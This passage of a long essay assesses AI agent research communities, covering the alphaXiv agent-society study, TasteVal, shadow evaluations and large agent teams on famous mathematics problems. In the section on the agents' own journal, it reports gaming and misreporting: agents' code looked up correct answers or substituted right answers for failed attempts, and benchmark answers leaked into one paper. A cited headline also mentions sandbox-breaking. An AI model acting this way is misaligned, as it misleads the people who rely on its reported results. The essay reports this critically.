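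This view can rest on the claim that people are better at choosing questions or that they have the right to choose them. Comparisons between agents and human researchers can test only the first claim. They can show whether agents are worse at telling important questions from trivial ones, and any gap may close as models improve. Even without a gap, people might have good reason to keep responsibility for the scientific roadmap, as Botvinick and Gershman want. A government that funds research on malaria instead of migraine is choosing whom to help, and excellent judgement would not give agents the right to make that choice for everyone.

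### Where people come in now

Most automated research systems already leave people to choose the question. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed these systems and found that in most of them a person sets the goal at the start, judges the result at the end and has little say in between. A smaller number let people comment after each stage or revise the research plan, and only a few let them interrupt at any time.

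Agents seldom ask for help, either. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small model, ten research tasks and a way to ask a user questions. Even when encouraged to ask, it asked only one question across all ten tasks. When something it needed was missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 for an agent that could not ask. Every question got the same automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the lower score is not evidence that human help does harm.

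Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem that the theorist had not had time to publish. The model planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs. The theorist set the direction, pointed out relevant work missing from the draft and corrected a false assumption in one of the supporting results. Without an expert, the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. But Emami and colleagues acknowledge that in experiments, people and AI working together rarely outperform both the people alone and the AI alone.

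### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The largest comparison between a community of agents and human researchers is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv released with more than 40 co-authors in November 2026. Schmidgall had earlier built AgentRxiv with Moor. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the project began with one laboratory, grew to five and then to 35. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies and posted them to a shared server with their code and data. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

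The human operators of each laboratory chose the broad themes, supplied the hardware and set the budgets, but were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, choosing the hypothesis, design and analysis. The agents also exchanged criticisms, scripts and protocols, and sent about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

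Some habits that developed among the agents would improve many human fields. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Bao and colleagues had found that models rarely propose that an effect is absent, but these agents evidently had no difficulty reporting when they failed to find one.

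They were much worse at saying what such a failure meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. That is a serious mistake when the experiment is small. If a method raises accuracy on a yes-or-no task from 50% to 55%, a test with 100 questions will fail to detect the improvement about five times in six. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

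The community also showed little sign of building up knowledge. Citation chains were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader, much as the simulated people in Lazer and Friedman's model do.

The study covers only computational research, and most of its experiments used freely available language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much their human operators intervened, so the agents may have had more help than the rules allowed.

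### The agents' own journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose authors, editors and referees were agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65, or less than four cents each. At first its referees read only the text of a submission. When the referee panel ran out of credit and stopped, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found that all three misdescribed their experiments. One program looked up the correct answers, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the right answer.

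Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and on revised versions that disclosed the limitation. The referees objected to 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the revised ones. If the journal had rejected every paper that drew the objection, it would have accepted 6 of the 16 revised versions and 5 of the flawed ones. That gives an s/f of 1.2, even lower than the 1.5 for the manuscript-only reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested. The sample is small, but reviewers this weak would barely improve a community's record.

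Running the code made the referees' comments far more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the main conclusion of the paper they addressed, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Nobody could tell which major criticisms were fatal until the scripts had run. The figure of 77 out of 156 has been widely reported, but it counts criticisms rather than papers. Several criticisms can concern the same paper, so the figure does not mean that half of the agents' conclusions were wrong.

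All of this favours artifact review over manuscript-only review, whether people or agents do it. Agents were good at comparing a claim with the code behind it. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that they also found substantial errors in papers by people. So there is a reasonable case for letting agents check results without human help, but a much weaker one for letting them decide which results matter.

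### How the papers compared with human work

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of the agents' studies with preprints written by people in the same months. They removed the authors' names and had two Gemini models rate the full texts on a ten-point scale. The iXBT article gives the average scores.

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
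| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead in rigour is much larger than their deficit in novelty, but Maier points out that their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from human ones. The result is therefore better evidence for the first laboratory's procedures than for connecting hundreds of agents.

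The judges saw only the text, so they rated how rigorous a paper appeared to be. In the same project, all 21 set-ups for judging papers from their text failed a basic check that compared real text with text that had its words scrambled. Bao and colleagues also found that general models' ratings of hypotheses agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings. A difference of 0.4 points in novelty, as judged by two related models, is therefore weak evidence of what human experts would have thought.

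A more detailed comparison covered the agents' largest line of research, continual learning, which is the problem of training a model on new tasks without making it worse at old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting (Times Higher Education gives 89%), compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agent had built.

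This comparison is unfair to the agents, because conferences reject most submissions and prefer papers with something new in them. If a conference accepted a quarter of the agents' studies and chose them purely for new concepts, the share with a new concept could rise from 20% to 80%, close to the human figure. Choosing purely for successful solutions could raise the share with one only from 11% to 44%, well short of the human figure of 76%, so selection cannot explain the whole difference. Real conferences also select much less precisely than this, so a substantial gap in new concepts probably remains too.

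When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use. This suggests that the agents' weakness was partly in what they did after they had an answer.

The agents' choice of topics is harder to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues report that, without human direction, agents clustered around small language models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Limited budgets could explain the small models but not the slight variations, since testing a new kind of question need not require a larger budget than testing an old one. People chose the themes, so the study measures how well agents choose questions within a subject, not how well they choose the subject.

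Ahmad and colleagues conclude that better models will probably reduce coding mistakes, but that original questions and durable conclusions still depend on people. That is a fair reading for these agents in this field. But the study did not give human researchers the same budgets and themes, so it does not show how much more original they would have been under those limits.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

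*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot find the answer online or remember it from training. That paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then review the agent's work as if for a conference.

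The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was given before. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate budget for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews from one of them and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

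The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, but the only technical fault that needed a person was a bug in the scaffold.

But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original researchers gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the choice of data and experiments was badly justified and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. However, they found a few minor results interesting, such as one suggesting that training a model only on the style of harmful answers does not make it misbehave more widely.

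Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

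Feedback did not lead the agents to correct their approach. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a fresh agent with no record of the failed approaches, but rarely did. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

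Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, with several agents sharing the work. The system spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it found one worth testing at scale. It used real data where Opus 4.8 had relied on artificial changes, but it also failed to produce an original contribution.

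These runs only partly test the view, because people gave the agents their questions. The agents lacked judgement about the smaller questions that arise within a project, such as whether to drop a hypothesis after a failed test or design a better test. If that is the main weakness, people would have to stay involved after supplying a good question, or the community would need rules that do the same job. Station's rule against switching projects early is one attempt at this. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar by telling the Opus 4.8 agents to explore for 48 hours before they started writing. But a second agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and both agents still settled on an approach too early.

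Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The bug in the scaffold reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset lost some of what the agent had learned. None of this seems enough to explain the gap between a score of 1 or 2 and an acceptance. A greater limitation is that both models are now old by the field's standards, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

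### Choosing experiments when there is a score

A newer model did far better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark measures only the last two. It has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Each gives the researcher a fixed problem and a score to improve.

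Jaffe and Sherburn split the work to separate judgement from programming skill. The researcher, which may be a model or a person, only describes experiments and draws conclusions. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports back. The researcher has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and must finish within 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. So on each task the models had to beat only the best of the few experts who had tried it, not the best of all 24.

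The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert's final score comes after 40 hours and the model first reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on seven of the tasks, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts.

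The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results have improved far more slowly.

A multiplier of 2.3 is still valuable for a community with limited computing, since the same chips would do the work of more than twice as many. But the measure assumes that experiments run one after another, so it doesn't show how much a thousand agents working in parallel would gain.

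TasteVal and the shadow evaluations both gave agents a question and tested how well they chose experiments, yet their results seem to disagree. Part of the difference may be progress, since Opus 5.5 is a later model than Opus 4.8. The tasks also differ in their feedback. In TasteVal, each submission returns a score, so an agent learns within hours whether an idea has worked and cannot conclude that a weak result is good enough. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had no score to show that it had given up too early. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and that this may overstate progress. Running Opus 5.5 on a shadow evaluation would help separate the two explanations.

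### Whether choosing problems is the same skill

*TastyBench*, an earlier proposal for measuring research judgement, uses the term "tactical taste" for designing experiments and analysing results. It compares this to choosing how to climb a mountain, which is a separate decision from choosing which mountain to climb.

Skill at answering questions may not bring skill at choosing them. Suppose a question has probability p of yielding an answer, the answer is worth V, and the work costs c. The expected return per unit of cost is pV/c. If question A has p = 0.5 and V = 2, and question B has p = 0.05 and V = 100, then at a cost of 1 each, A returns 1 and B returns 5. A researcher who needs half as many experiments doubles both returns, but B is still five times better. An agent that estimates p and c very well but treats all answers as equally valuable will choose A every time.

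TasteVal gives every researcher the same problem, which fixes V in advance. Its result is strong evidence that models can lower c, and perhaps raise p, on problems with a score, but it provides no evidence about V.

The two skills overlap. A long project contains many small choices of problem, and an agent that can tell which result would change its conclusions has part of what it needs for larger choices. Estimating whether a question is answerable is also much of the work of choosing it. But experiments return results in hours or days, which gives developers plenty of examples to train a model on, whereas a question's importance may take years to become clear and depends on what other researchers do with the answer. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since people face the same delay and must learn from a few dozen projects in a career, while a model can learn from the history of every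 field.

Tests of how well models choose problems are rarer. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to testing this than TasteVal does. A model has to identify which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, and the models did worse than people. A reader commenting on *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements, and that before the discussion they had agreed no better than chance. The reply accepted both points.

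If experts agree on the better proposal only after talking it over, that casts some doubt on the view that people have a reliable sense of what is worth asking, and it makes a single expert's choice weak guidance for a community of agents. It is also a reason to test agents that can discuss proposals with one another, which the benchmark did not do. And TASTE measures agreement with experts, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, so a model would score lower for choosing a good idea that the experts had overlooked.

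Researchers also disagree about whether ideas are the weak point. Jeff Clune, who worked on the AI Scientist, told Scientific American that some of its ideas seemed truly creative but that it struggled to carry them out. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents choose their own ideas and judged experimental rigour to be the main weakness. In the alphaXiv study, by contrast, execution looked strong but the ideas looked weak. The studies used different models and judged the work differently, but one plausible explanation is that better engineering has made weak ideas easier to notice.

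The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the view. The agents tested so far chose less original questions than people did and were poor at deciding what to do when a hypothesis failed. None of the tests shows that these weaknesses are permanent, and the rapid improvement on TasteVal gives reason to expect some to shrink, especially where results come back quickly.

Even if people remain better at choosing questions, a community of agents could still outdo them at finding answers. The agents could work on the many well-known problems that human researchers have already chosen but not solved.

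## What large agent teams have achieved on problems people had not solved

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and university researchers set teams of about sixty to 37,000 agents to work on problems people had not solved, and the teams solved several of them. These results are direct evidence on whether agents can outdo human researchers at finding answers. They are weaker evidence that teamwork was the reason, because almost nobody also gave the same problem to a single agent using the same model.

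### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, the speed of a flow that starts smooth could grow without limit within a finite time. Mathematicians call this "blowup", and it would mean the equations no longer described a real fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official statement has four versions. A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D require an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

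OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of agents proved statements C and D. In their example, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up. The energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. If the region halves in every direction, it holds an eighth as much fluid, so the speed there can rise to √8 (about 2.8) times its previous value without adding energy. The difficulty was making the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow enormous while cancelling precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

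Starting on 1 September, OpenAI used groups of agents running an unreleased model to try every open Millennium Prize Problem and some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups, much as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch would have done.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a solution that blows up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. After the groups had worked separately for a while, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

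The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The models by Zollman and by Lazer and Friedman support letting groups work apart before they share. But OpenAI reported no run without sharing, so it is unknown how much the sharing helped. OpenAI's staff also chose the problem, the model and when to share. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair.

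The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

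### Who got there first

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years working towards a blowup with an outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference. The forces in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's examples were irregular, while the prize problem requires a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up the approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. He worked with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician acting in a private capacity, and they used Claude and Codex. By mid-August they had found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes this result as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes.

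OpenAI says that rumours about this work prompted its whole effort, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of the unpublished work. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule this out. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

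Some details support OpenAI's claim that its agents found the proof themselves. Staff assigned agents to all four versions of the problem, so nobody needed a tip to try the versions with a force. OpenAI's Euler result also differs from the pair's because it uses no force.

Even so, the agents had earlier work to build on, since they could presumably read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers in the stored copy of the internet. The rumour was useful too, because a company that hears somebody has solved a famous problem has good reason to think such problems are within reach and to spend millions of dollars trying.

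On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. Two people working with AI had thus overtaken the team of 10,000 agents in about ten weeks, though they had newer models and could study OpenAI's proof.

### Zeros of the zeta function

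Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The inputs at which the function equals zero are called its zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. While the hypothesis remained unproved, mathematicians measured progress partly by the share of these zeros that they could prove to be on the line. That share was 41.6% until August 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

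Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It generated and tried 650 ideas, but none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it started about 60 other agents, called subagents, and directed them for a day and a half. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

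The second attempt did not prove the hypothesis either, but it produced the new bound. The proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent papers that made an older technique work without assuming the hypothesis. Its main step resembles a simple fact about lists of numbers. If the numbers add up to a positive total T and their squares add up to S, at least T²/S of them must be positive. For example, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, at least seven of them must be positive, whatever the individual values are. In Claude's proof, zeros on the line correspond to positive directions of a mathematical object called a quadratic form, and zeros off the line correspond to negative directions. Similar totals then give a minimum number of zeros on the line.

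This is the kind of discovery optimists expect from a community, because it joins ideas that different people had published separately. But the subagents were copies of one model, so they did not bring different knowledge to the team.

The subagents also checked the result. Some looked for counterexamples, some searched 54 papers to see whether it was already known, and some proved it again from scratch. Copies of a model may make the same mistakes, so the checks by people and in Lean are stronger evidence. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and the result passed a check in Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that another proof later reached the same bounds by a different method.

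The second attempt also explored its ideas in much more depth, so its success does not show that the subagents made the difference. A fair test would not have taken long, since the two attempts together used 31 million output tokens, which one agent writing 100 tokens a second could produce in under four days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as the new Navier–Stokes result. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

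The proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a possible substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, by combining two ideas in a simplified setting. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied many of the later steps. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

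In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes about Claude as a single partner, and nothing in this account suggests that a large team found the idea. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he did not say which version of Claude he used.

However, many copies of the model probably wrote out the proof, because it fills 17 million lines of Lean. When Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean earlier in the year, it used about 6 billion output tokens for 13 million lines. At the same rate, 17 million lines would take nearly 8 billion tokens. Producing that many in six weeks would require an average of about 2,200 tokens per second, far more than one copy of a model normally manages. The evidence suggests that one person and one model found the main ideas together, and that parallel copies helped with the details.

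A looser kind of community also contributed, in that one company's published result helped an employee of its rival. Alpöge, who works for a rival of OpenAI, begins the timeline of the work with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

Human mathematicians may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written more than 900 pages of a different proof without AI, though he says the draft still has many problems.

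Checking the Lean proof took a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four steps:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
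- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last step guards against a bug in any one checker. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* notes that a bug in Lean had briefly let through a false disproof of another famous conjecture that summer. Checkers with separately written code are much less likely to share a bug than nine language models are to make the same mistake.

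Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. Many mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would contain, and identifying those ideas will take them months.

### Coordinating very long proofs

People had been unable to finish putting some of the longest proofs in mathematics into Lean, though doing so does not establish new theorems. This work also provides the best evidence on how to coordinate a large team.

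The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists every such group. Groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry, and simple groups cannot be broken down into smaller ones, much as prime numbers cannot be factored. According to Scientific American, the proof runs to some 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker use its history in *Big mathematics* to examine the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. One Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

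In October 2026 Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, announced that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized published mathematical arguments in 24 days. The agents found errors in the arguments, most of them minor. The company later formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages, in some 16 million lines of the proof language Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom imposed only a loose hierarchy on that project and that the agents found tasks for themselves.

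Work on a proof is unusually easy to divide among agents because an agent can use a theorem without knowing its proof. The agents don't have to trust one another's results the way Hardwig's physicists do, because Lean checks every piece.

The agents still need to keep track of which pieces exist. Anthropic's first attempt to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem with several agents stalled because they lost track of the state of the project, according to Mereja. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps all the statements in one shared tree and records which depend on which. Each task is to prove a single theorem. Dozens of agents proved about 29,500 theorems in 11 days.

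A shared record fixed a problem that had stopped the earlier attempt, which is some of the best evidence from any of these projects that organisation matters. It was not a controlled experiment, though, since the final proof included work from earlier attempts. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic's several unsuccessful attempts contributed about 7% of that proof, not counting boilerplate.

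Anthropic later repeated the job with 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on iXBT, describes how they organised themselves. The company supplied 60 statements to prove, a short outline of the classical approach, the definitions and 47 minor results from the first project. One agent led the other 999, and within ten minutes it had set up a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans and recording finished work.

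The leader first assigned a group of 16 or 17 helpers to nearly every statement. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three. The leader then set aside the 47 statements that the helpers thought too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the hard ones, the helpers increasingly created and took on their own subtasks without waiting for orders.

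The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. About 750 helpers worked on it, splitting it into 2,418 subtasks in a tree up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the complete proof 18 minutes later.

The second proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens. A stronger model produced it without the special platform, which suggests that better base models can do some of what a scaffold does. The agents had a head start from the first project, so the improvement is not all due to the model. They also still used a shared record, which they built themselves.

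### Searching for new biology

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. The search shows that agents can find an unusual pattern in a very large dataset, but an experiment has to establish whether the pattern matters.

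Researchers in Copenhagen had made what one of them, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, called "essentially the same finding". They had also shared their unpublished work with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

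If Mestre is right about the guidance, people did some of the work that the announcement credited to the agents. If the two findings are the same, human researchers made the discovery before the agents did.

Stanford's virtual biotech, described in *Science* in 2026, used up to 37,000 agents, nearly four times as many as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team. That number mainly reflects how many pieces of work the agents could do separately, as in OpenAI's mouse-brain study.

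### What the disputes mean for sharing results

In both disputes, scientists had used a company's AI tools on unpublished work, and that company then announced a related result. Neither case shows that the company took anything, but Axios asks whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries at all. Such doubts could do harm even if every suspicion is wrong, because scientists who fear losing credit before they publish have reason to keep their drafts away from the systems that could help them most.

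The rush for priority is also changing how mathematicians publish. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they now use Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim theorems before writing them up in a form that people can follow. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that companies harm the subject by using its problems as benchmarks. An agent community that draws on human work has a practical reason to help settle this conflict, because it depends on people sharing their ideas.

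### How much of the success is due to the teams

The table compares the main projects.

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |
| Euler without an outside force | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not reported |
| Zeros of the zeta function | about 60 | a day and a half (second attempt) | 31 million (both attempts) |
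| Riemann hypothesis | not reported | about six weeks | not reported |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, first version | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, second version | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion |
| Finite simple groups in Lean | dozens | 24 days | not reported |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | about 950 | 21 hours | not reported |

The number of agents is a poor guide to the importance of the result. One mathematician working with a model solved the most famous problem on the list, and there is no sign that a large team was behind the main idea. Single systems have also had smaller successes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, largely on its own, finished a calculation about black holes that physicists had abandoned as too laborious.

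Large teams are clearly faster than a single agent. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write the 130 billion tokens that went into the Navier–Stokes proof. Xu and colleagues' proof that one agent can play every role in a team still holds, but a single agent would be too slow to be practical here. At this scale, the practical alternatives to a community are thousands of copies working separately or a better model, and OpenAI has not reported a comparison with either. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore shows what 10,000 communicating agents can do, but not how much their 2.7 million messages helped.

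The agents in these mathematical teams were also copies of some of the strongest general models, not narrow systems like DENDRAL. The Fermat projects come closest to Drexler's picture of research as a collection of bounded services, since a helper could prove one small theorem without understanding the whole proof. But each small theorem needed a capable prover, and nobody has shown that a thousand weak models could do the same work with the same database.

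Most of the successes were in mathematics, where a team can try many ideas and use a program to reject the bad ones. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries by AI have been in areas where verification is relatively fast. The enzyme search was an exception, and it shows why successes are less common outside those areas. The agents found the system in 21 hours, but its function was still unknown weeks later.

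The agents solved these mathematical problems in days or weeks, after mathematicians had worked on them for decades. These results compare well with human science, but they are a selective sample because companies announce successes more readily than failures. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium Prize Problem and solved one, and the first 650 ideas Claude tried on the Riemann hypothesis all failed.

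The teams also relied on human work, some of it very recent, just as human mathematicians build on one another's papers. So nobody has yet observed a community of agents that works separately from human science and competes with it. In the Navier–Stokes case, the closest rivals were two mathematicians who were also using AI.

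## What limits the gain from adding more systems

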